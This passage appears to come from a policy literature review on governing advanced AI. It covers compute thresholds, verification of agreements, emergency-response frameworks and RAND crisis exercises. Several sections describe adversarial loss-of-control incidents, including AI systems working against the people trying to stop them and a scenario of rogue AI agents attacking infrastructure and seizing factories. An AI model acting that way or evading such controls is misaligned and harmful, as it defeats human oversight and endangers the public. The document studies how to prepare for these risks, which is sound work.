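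Algorithms resemble nuclear secrets more than nuclear material, and nuclear secrets have been hard to keep. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite the security at Los Alamos. Toby Ord, another author in Hatz's review, concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind a secret project and leave it little time for safety work.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is today, but a fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now will take 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ after *t* years. The table compares this with the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume.

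| | Sixfold gain each year | Threefold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| After 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, today's 10²⁶ model would fit under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ in about two years and seven months.

A developer who wanted to finish the 10²⁶ run in three months would need about 13,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at full speed, which would require a large data centre. Two years later, about 360 chips would be enough, and they would fit in part of an ordinary office building. Real training runs are less efficient and might need two or three times as many chips, but the ratio stays the same.

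This problem has already arisen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ calculations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. A rule that relied on this number alone would have missed most of the models that one of the leading companies released that year. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that a government cannot work out a model's training compute from its capabilities alone.

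backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that the largest Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶. By Nesov's guess, Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and this year's better methods would bring an equivalent model down to about 10²⁶. These are only one commenter's estimates, but the distinction is important. A threshold can still catch the very largest runs while missing models that were at the frontier a year earlier. Whether that is good enough depends on how dangerous last year's models are.

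Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to watch many more organisations, including universities and small firms, and might have to inspect much of the technology industry to catch one offender. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure. Companies would agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss has an advantage over counting calculations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage behind the recent gains. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure loss.

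A cap on compute still has some value because it slows the leading developers. Better algorithms help people who stay under the cap, but they would also help a developer with a hundred times more computing power. The delay from the cap shrinks as algorithms improve.

### Checking an AI agreement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable with current technology, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors cannot yet carry out the most rigorous form, in which they would arrive at short notice, take some chips apart and look for active deception.

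Continuous monitoring could follow the example of the START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which inspectors watched the gates of missile factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers joint monitoring of data-centre gates highly feasible within two years. International inspectors might also install their own cameras to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies chips.

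An agreement might allow companies to run existing models but not train new ones, and a camera cannot show which of these a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues propose limiting the speed of connections between chips, because large-scale training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions usually does. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly selected chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

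*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something closer to the IAEA's accounting. Companies would log all their computing time by purpose, auditors would check the logs, and the public would see the totals. In the paper's example, the share of computing time spent on making AI more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that error is about 60,000 chips, several times the number needed for the 10²⁶ run, which is the same problem as at the plutonium plant.

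Experts disagree about whether this makes verification workable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Vadim Kozyulin, an analyst at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls verification "practically impossible" in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), citing secrecy, the number of users and the many uses of the technology. Part of the disagreement is about what needs verifying. Kozyulin was discussing a comprehensive ban, which would require finding small projects and forbidden research. Limits on large training runs in known data centres are much easier to verify, and Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear arms control, also in Hatz's review, concludes that the difficulties of doing so could become manageable if governments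 concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Negotiators who disagree about inspections can still ban what they can monitor without them, as they did with nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the number of on-site inspections each year summed up the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban. The Americans wanted about seven, and the Soviets offered two or three. They never agreed, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and carried on testing underground. An AI agreement might similarly begin with large data centres and leave out what nobody can check. Development could then move to the part left out, as nuclear testing moved underground.

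### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield lists three common criticisms and answers each.

The most serious objection is probably that governments don't agree on the risk. Critics say that governments agreed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but still argue about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the leading states already treat frontier AI as a national security problem, and that tests of each new generation of models will supply evidence. Political support has grown since Belfield wrote. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A candidate for UN secretary-general called for rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin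 to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

But the criticism overstates Hiroshima's role in producing nuclear controls. The Baruch Plan failed even though everyone had seen what the bomb did in 1945. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the bombing, and the NPT followed 11 years later, once the superpowers had a common interest in it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only in a crisis. The nuclear record suggests that even a crisis would not be enough unless Washington and Beijing each expected the rules to make them safer.

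Critics also object that software is intangible. Belfield agrees that a finished model is, but points out that training one takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. If trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could monitor such a run much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This reply is still correct for the largest projects, but it is weaker than it was in 2024, because Anthropic's figures show that a company can reach or come close to the frontier with far less compute than outsiders had assumed.

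The last criticism is that the IAEA failed, but Belfield says most assessments find the opposite and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined. Membership proves little by itself, since North Korea was once a member. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations in 1992, but it left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better evidence is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb explain much of the difference, and nobody can say how much is due to the inspectors. The IAEA seems to have kept most of its members from cheating but failed to stop a few determined ones. That is a respectable result for nuclear weapons, but it might not be for superintelligence if one secret project could cause a catastrophe.

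### What researchers use the analogy for

Few of the 43 works propose copying a nuclear institution outright, so Hatz argues that many critics of the analogy are attacking a use that researchers seldom make of it. Some works borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which relies on threats of sabotage. Others identify mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan's apparent unfairness, or cite the 1940s to show that serious people once considered radical ideas. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the concept of international control and propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI while sharing its benefits more widely.

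This defence is convincing but limited. A failed plan can teach as much as a successful one, but Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so people who think the comparison is useless are mostly absent. The works also rely on a single history, so nobody can test how many countries would have built a bomb without the IAEA.

Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple safety methods were easier to share than complex technology, which required close cooperation and a great deal of trust because each side risked revealing secrets. AI safety institutes could apply this now by exchanging test methods and incident reports before they discuss how their countries' most advanced systems work.

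Wasil also points to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information during a nuclear emergency and lets countries ask for help, under conventions that governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. The centre does not look for violations, and an AI equivalent would not need a compute threshold or access to anyone's data centres.

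## Disaster organisations and plans for an AI emergency

The 1986 conventions were a response to the Soviet Union's delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April, but the government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive particles on their shoes. Other governments had lost more than two days in which they could have tested milk or told people to stay indoors.

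An AI emergency could start in the same way, with the people who know about it in one country and the people at risk in many others. Disaster organisations have worked on that problem for decades. Their rules differ mainly in what triggers a response, who has to report and who makes the main decision.

| Body or rule | Trigger | Duty to report | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification convention (1986) | A radioactive release that could endanger another country | The state responsible must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk | That state judges whether the accident qualifies |
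| Assistance convention (1986) | A state asks for help | The state describes the help it needs | The state directs the help on its own territory |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | A disease or other health event that may become an international emergency | The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event | WHO's director-general, advised by an emergency committee |
| UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | None, because it works on prevention | Governments report progress voluntarily | Each government |
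| UN assessment teams | A request from the affected country | None | The affected government, which can refuse entry |
| US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Usually a request from a state governor | The governor must explain why the state cannot cope | The President |

### Nuclear accidents

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is easy to copy because it requires little of governments. After an accident, a government must report what happened, when and where, then send details as it learns them, such as the likely cause, the weather and any protective measures. Every member and the IAEA keep a contact point open at all hours, and the IAEA passes warnings on. Governments could quickly name similar contacts for AI emergencies without a treaty.

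According to the IAEA, the convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October 1986, six months after the accident. That is unusually fast for a treaty, and it probably helped that the convention did not restrict reactors.

Its weakness is that each government decides whether its own accidents must be reported. Governments face no penalty for keeping quiet and can opt out of binding arbitration. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no government sent a notification. The amounts were too small to harm people in Europe, so a government could argue that the duty never applied.

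Monitoring stations found the ruthenium, but no instrument in Stockholm can detect an accident inside an AI laboratory in California or Hangzhou. If an AI convention had the same weakness, other countries would learn of such an accident only through leaks and intelligence.

The assistance convention may matter more to most governments, since few have a frontier developer to report on. In 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, specialists from several countries helped treat the victims. A country whose hospitals failed because of a foreign AI system would also need outside experts. Many of those experts work for AI companies, so an AI version of the convention would need a way to call on private staff.

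### Epidemics

WHO's current rules date from 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak showed how much harm a government could do by hiding a new disease. A government must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox or a new human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread abroad and whether it may lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must report the event. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or journalists.

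The World Health Organization's emergency committee is a panel of outside experts. It first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again. Most European countries closed their schools about six weeks later.

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency a little late, but the larger failure came afterwards, because it could recommend measures but not enforce them. Chatham House describes the global response as improvised, with policies ranging from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's strict quarantines. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. An AI body given only WHO's power to declare an emergency could expect a similar result.

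WHO's practice of having a named person make the decision is still worth copying, because a committee that must agree may decide too late to be useful. In July 2022 the director-general declared mpox an emergency although most of WHO's emergency committee had advised against it.

### Assessment teams and prevention

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction helps governments prepare for disasters. Under a framework adopted in 2015, governments report their disaster losses and their progress. The framework also called for many more countries to have national and local disaster plans by 2020. The number of national plans has grown a great deal, but many countries missed the deadline and faced no penalty. A voluntary target for AI preparedness would probably have similar results.

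A different UN office sends assessment teams, which can reach most countries within 12 to 48 hours. They find out what has happened and help coordinate aid, but only if the government lets them in. When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008, leaving about 138,000 people dead or missing, the military government delayed visas for foreign relief workers, including UN assessment staff.

Chatham House wants similar rapid-response teams for AI, staffed by experts from the AI safety institutes. It would begin with countries that already share intelligence, such as G7 or Five Eyes members. Those countries are the easiest place to start, but a team of American and British officials would struggle to get into a Chinese data centre. A team would also need records that only the developer holds, so it would depend on the developer's consent as well as the government's.

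### FEMA and the 2022 act

In the United States, a governor whose state cannot cope with a disaster can ask the President for a declaration, which releases federal money and staff. President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore. The legal process had worked, but people in New Orleans still waited days for food, water and buses because the relief organisation was not ready.

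The usual procedure, which relies on a governor's request, is also designed for disasters that happen in a particular place. It would not suit a case in which an AI system disrupted banks in forty states, although the President can act without a governor's request where the federal government has primary responsibility.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess risks that could set back civilisation, including those from emerging technologies, and to add to federal response plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs. RAND researchers published the first assessment, which covered AI, in October 2024.

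The act usefully includes AI in federal disaster planning, but it creates no new power to intervene in a company or a data centre. It also requires a new assessment only every ten years, a long interval for AI given that no large language model existed ten years before the first assessment.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

Someone has to decide which AI incidents warrant an urgent notice. The World Internet Conference counts more than 7,900 documented AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. A body that received an urgent notice about every incident would get more than 20 a day and would soon start to ignore them.

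In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also take different approaches to escalation, so an engineer at one developer might raise an alarm over something that a competitor would only log.

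*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for escalating AI incidents and tests them on ten cases. Officials first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls in an excluded field, such as military use. As under WHO's smallpox rule, they then escalate some events straight to the highest level even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control.

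In all other cases, officials look for earlier incidents with the same cause, then judge how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. They also consider near misses. The result is an international response, a lower-level alert or no action.

Five of the ten cases led to an international response, two to an alert and three to nothing. The loss-of-control case, which involved a misaligned autonomous agent, produced only an alert. The military AI targeting case was eliminated at the start because existing rules exclude it. The 1986 convention has a similar gap, since governments may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to. Ten cases are too few to show that the criteria are right, but they expose problems in current law.

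One problem is that existing laws mostly require developers to report incidents only after they cause harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may never learn of that harm, because it happens elsewhere, perhaps months later. The EU's AI Act has much the same problem.

Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An emergency body cannot treat this as a new event every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set limit.

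The same approach might help with a slow handover of decisions to AI, which ordinary emergency plans handle badly. For example, a regulator could track the share of a bank's automated lending decisions that a person really checks, and step in if it fell below an agreed level.

### RAND's and Apollo's plans

Somani and colleagues divide the work between developers and governments.

| Stage | Developers | Governments |
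|---|---|---|
| Detection | Develop standard, reliable tests | Agree a definition and warning signs with developers, and track computing resources |
| Escalation | Write clear protocols and rehearse them | Consider compulsory reporting, and protect whistleblowers |
| Containment | Prepare fast and flexible measures | Help to protect model weights and key algorithms from theft |

Developers would do most of the detection under this plan, which is realistic because they see the models first. But the plan therefore relies on the companies' own tests, and Somani and colleagues point out that independent evaluators check few of these. A recommendation to "consider" compulsory reporting therefore seems too weak.

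Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluator Apollo Research, sort loss of control by severity and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm, but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it with great effort. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. An emergency plan is useful mainly in the bounded case, since a deviation needs only ordinary repairs.

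The categories come from 12 scenarios that Apollo Research extracted from 130 works. Their boundaries are rough because they organise what experts have imagined, as there is no record of real cases. But borrowing the lower threshold from existing disaster policy was sensible, because officials already know what a national-level event is and can recognise one without a theory of AI.

Most of Apollo's playbook concerns what an organisation does before an emergency. The organisation should ask where it is using an AI system, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system that schedules maintenance for a power company needs to read equipment logs, but it probably does not need to operate switches. If it cannot operate them, a failure will cause late repairs instead of a blackout.

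Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to erode such limits. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong. From then on, safety would depend on permanent monitoring and on emergency plans that officials can easily carry out. They argue that a loss-of-control threat is then almost bound to arise, but the argument is theoretical and they give no probabilities. Limiting AI systems' permissions is good advice even for someone who rejects this argument, because it also reduces the damage from ordinary software faults and hackers.

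### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, covers the response to an emergency in more detail. It distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too fast or people depend on them too much, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Engineers set the limits beforehand, so nobody has to decide in the moment, and operators can restart the system once they understand the fault. If the circuit breaker fails, the system should disconnect.

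An adversarial incident calls for deliberate escalation. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government than the last and stays in place until officials confirm that the threat is over. In both cases, the response depends on how severe the incident is.

| Severity | What officials restrict | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic shut-off and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
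| Class 1 | Networks and computing power | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators | Network shutdowns, coordinated with other countries |
| Class 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore use them only if human control is threatened, the evidence is very strong, and the highest political level approves. More generally, officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

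In an example with invented figures, shutting down a region's data centres would cost $20 billion and prevent $400 billion of damage if the threat is real. The shutdown is worth its cost if officials think there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the threat is real. If hospitals and food distributors had backup systems that cut the cost to $4 billion, a 1 per cent chance would be enough.

The best argument for what Gruetzemacher calls resilience to containment is that stocks of food and medicine and spare power supplies make leaders more willing to act early. These supplies would also help in a war or a solar storm. Another form of resilience aims to keep recovery possible, for instance by making sure that people can always shut down large power plants by hand. Gruetzemacher's further suggestion that strong preparations might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover is much more speculative.

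The order of decisions is detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. Officials who restart everything after containment, without removing the threat, may have to repeat the whole sequence. Recovery means restoring government, communications and supply chains, but it should also leave people free to change course later. They would not have that freedom if one company or ministry controlled all remaining AI.

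*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* usefully adds that the government could order every relevant developer to fix a weakness that one company's incident revealed. Aviation regulators do this when a fault found in one aircraft affects the whole model.

Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between the classes are unclear, and leaves out detection and verification. That omission is serious because officials cannot choose between a circuit breaker and escalation until they know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and they probably won't know in the first hour. The framework also puts slow dependence on AI under circuit breakers, where it fits badly because nobody can quickly switch off a system if the staff who used to do its work left years ago.

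A practical compromise would be to start every response with the same limited, reversible step, such as disconnecting the affected systems, and to investigate before doing anything more drastic.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible source of disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

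An established system stands behind the plan. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The committee asks companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly to incidents and review their response afterwards.

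However, Zhang and colleagues note that the existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and that the technical side of emergency response still needs much work. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and each frontier developer to commit in advance to specific safety measures for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare this to building codes that require fire resistance, as opposed to fire escapes.

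The comparison also shows what they leave for others to settle, since better building codes do not establish who orders an evacuation. China has an advantage because its emergency system already has officials who decide this for floods and epidemics, so adding AI may take less time than creating a new agency. However, the early weeks of COVID-19 give reason to doubt that local officials would report an AI accident promptly.

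California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* warns that the US has no federal plan for what happens after an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### Emergencies that cross borders

National plans apply only within a country's borders. During the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, Indonesia could ban the product, and Britain's regulator and California's attorney general could demand answers, but Just Security points out that none of them could compel action in another country. That case was legally simple because child sexual abuse material is illegal nearly everywhere, and a disputed loss-of-control incident would be much harder to handle.

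No treaty obliges a government to warn others about a dangerous AI incident, as the 1986 convention does for nuclear accidents. Jon Truby wants a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised communication channel, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A single channel would reduce confusion, but it would also be a single point of failure. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by a humanitarian worker, asks who would keep governments in touch if normal communications failed and false messages spread. Preparations should probably include a landline and officials who already know one another's voices.

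### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree on much of this in time. The United States and China put national advantage first, companies know more than their regulators, and international institutions are weak. Binding agreement may therefore become possible only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for governments than working together.

Chernobyl is its best-known case, and the timing supports the argument, since governments adopted both conventions five months after the accident. But these covered the easier issues, and governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves until 1994. They also negotiated through the IAEA, which was already 29 years old at the time of the accident.

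The 2008 financial crisis led to much deeper changes. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, and bank regulators agreed on stricter capital rules, known as Basel III. Chatham House gives four reasons for these changes: the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, central banks and finance ministries already existed, and they had the authority to act fast. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

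WannaCry, a piece of malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. Chatham House also credits the attack with helping to clarify the norms on which targets states should leave alone, but governments had begun to write those norms by 2015. Chatham House concedes that WannaCry produced very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. The case is therefore better evidence that a crisis can lead to national reform than that it can lead to global agreement.

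COVID-19 was far more destructive than any of these, but the agreement that followed is weak or non-binding on essential points such as access to vaccines. The size of a crisis evidently matters less than whether governments agree on what happened and suffer in similar ways.

An AI crisis might well resemble COVID-19 in this respect. Suppose an American company's model disabled hospitals in China. China would suffer most of the harm, the company would hold most of the evidence, and officials in Beijing would wonder whether it was an accident or an attack. China could retaliate, and the AI race could speed up. Joint investigation, which Chatham House recommends, is therefore one of the most valuable things to arrange beforehand.

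The strongest reason not to rely on a crisis is that governments may have no time to build anything afterwards. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and governments could not negotiate a treaty after a catastrophe from which recovery is impossible. Even a survivable crisis would leave little time. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would more than double in the five months that governments needed after Chernobyl.

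Chatham House's argument also applies less well to a slow crisis. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, gradual loss of control is more likely than sudden loss. A gradual loss would give governments more time to act but perhaps, as with climate change, no single event to shock them into acting. The argument therefore works best for a sudden, obvious and limited crisis, which governments cannot count on getting.

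Smaller incidents may be more useful. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) says damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, governments can use them for practice. International aviation rules require investigators to study serious near misses without assigning blame, so airlines can learn from them without a crash. An AI body could study near misses in the same way from its first week.

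Chatham House accepts that waiting for a crisis is second-best, and most of its recommendations are for work governments can do now. National laws would give officials temporary powers that take effect under defined conditions, and courts and parliaments would be able to check their use. Britain lacked such powers when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined its readiness in 2025.

Diplomats would also draft agreements in advance. The United States had a proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. A draft AI agreement would go out of date much sooner, especially if it set a fixed threshold for training compute, so someone would have to revise it every few months. A notification agreement would stay current for longer because it needs only a list of events, a deadline and a telephone line staffed at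 all times. If it copied the entry-into-force rule in the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents, three governments could bring it into force within a month, without waiting for the United States or China.

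## Crisis exercises, expert panels and public polls

Gaps in an emergency plan often become visible only when people try to follow it, and crisis exercises let them try before a real emergency. RAND runs a large programme of such exercises, called "Day After AGI". Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

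Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they debate what to recommend to the President. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they debate again. Notetakers record which judgements the players struggled to make, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished they already had.

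The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with very different groups. But players only have to recommend an action, so the exercise doesn't test whether a shutdown order would reach the right data centre or what would happen if its owner refused.

### A cyberattack of unknown origin

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" is the exercise closest to the loss-of-control emergencies in the national proposals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that they have spread worldwide and started taking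 over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
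| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw that they could not pursue all of these at once, because a government that mobilised against China would have trouble asking for its help a week later. All four groups therefore discussed investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure and military communications.

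Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Private companies own most of the machines, many of which come from abroad. The players did not know which machines were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which is a poor guide to what to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines. Two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights. The security risk is serious because an attacker might use the same switches.

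All the groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also agreed that the United States should set up a private channel to China for such an emergency, and that critical infrastructure needed backup systems. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they were counting on to coordinate their response, which is a good reason to run a scenario more than once.

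When discussing the public, players disagreed most sharply about whether civilians should help. Some thought the threat might justify a form of civil defence, perhaps including destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to recover. The two groups that discussed this agreed that the government needed a message ready, but they did not agree on what it should tell people to do.

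The players thought the government would need to analyse an unfamiliar AI model very quickly. They were unsure whether it should build its own team or arrange to borrow one from the AI companies, where most of the experts work. The exercise suggests that the main job of CAISI+ would be needed, but does not settle whether CAISI should do it.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one official among its 12 members. The results therefore partly reflect how analysts think a cabinet would behave.

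### A race with China and an artificial virus

In RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario, nobody has been hurt yet. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that the players in the six runs who most feared falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In game-theory terms, the players disagreed about the payoffs, and skill at crisis management could not have resolved that disagreement.

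The players' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI, so a dispute over definitions could affect whether the President's advisers think they have a week or a year. Some players believed that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they favoured responses that would have required bypassing normal government procedures. The players also wanted a way to check the key technical claims made by China and the American company.

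Many of their suggestions would have accelerated AI, including more investment, looser energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Rehearsing the arrival of AGI does not necessarily make a government more cautious.

The largest of the three published sets concerns biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had made biological threats somewhat worse or changed them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

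Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would be worthwhile even without an AI emergency, since it would also help against natural epidemics. Health agencies would do most of the work, so some of the most useful preparation for an AI emergency may happen outside any AI preparedness body.

### Exercises in Europe, Canada and Congress

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional national model backed by the government, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model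 with open weights and few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attacks.

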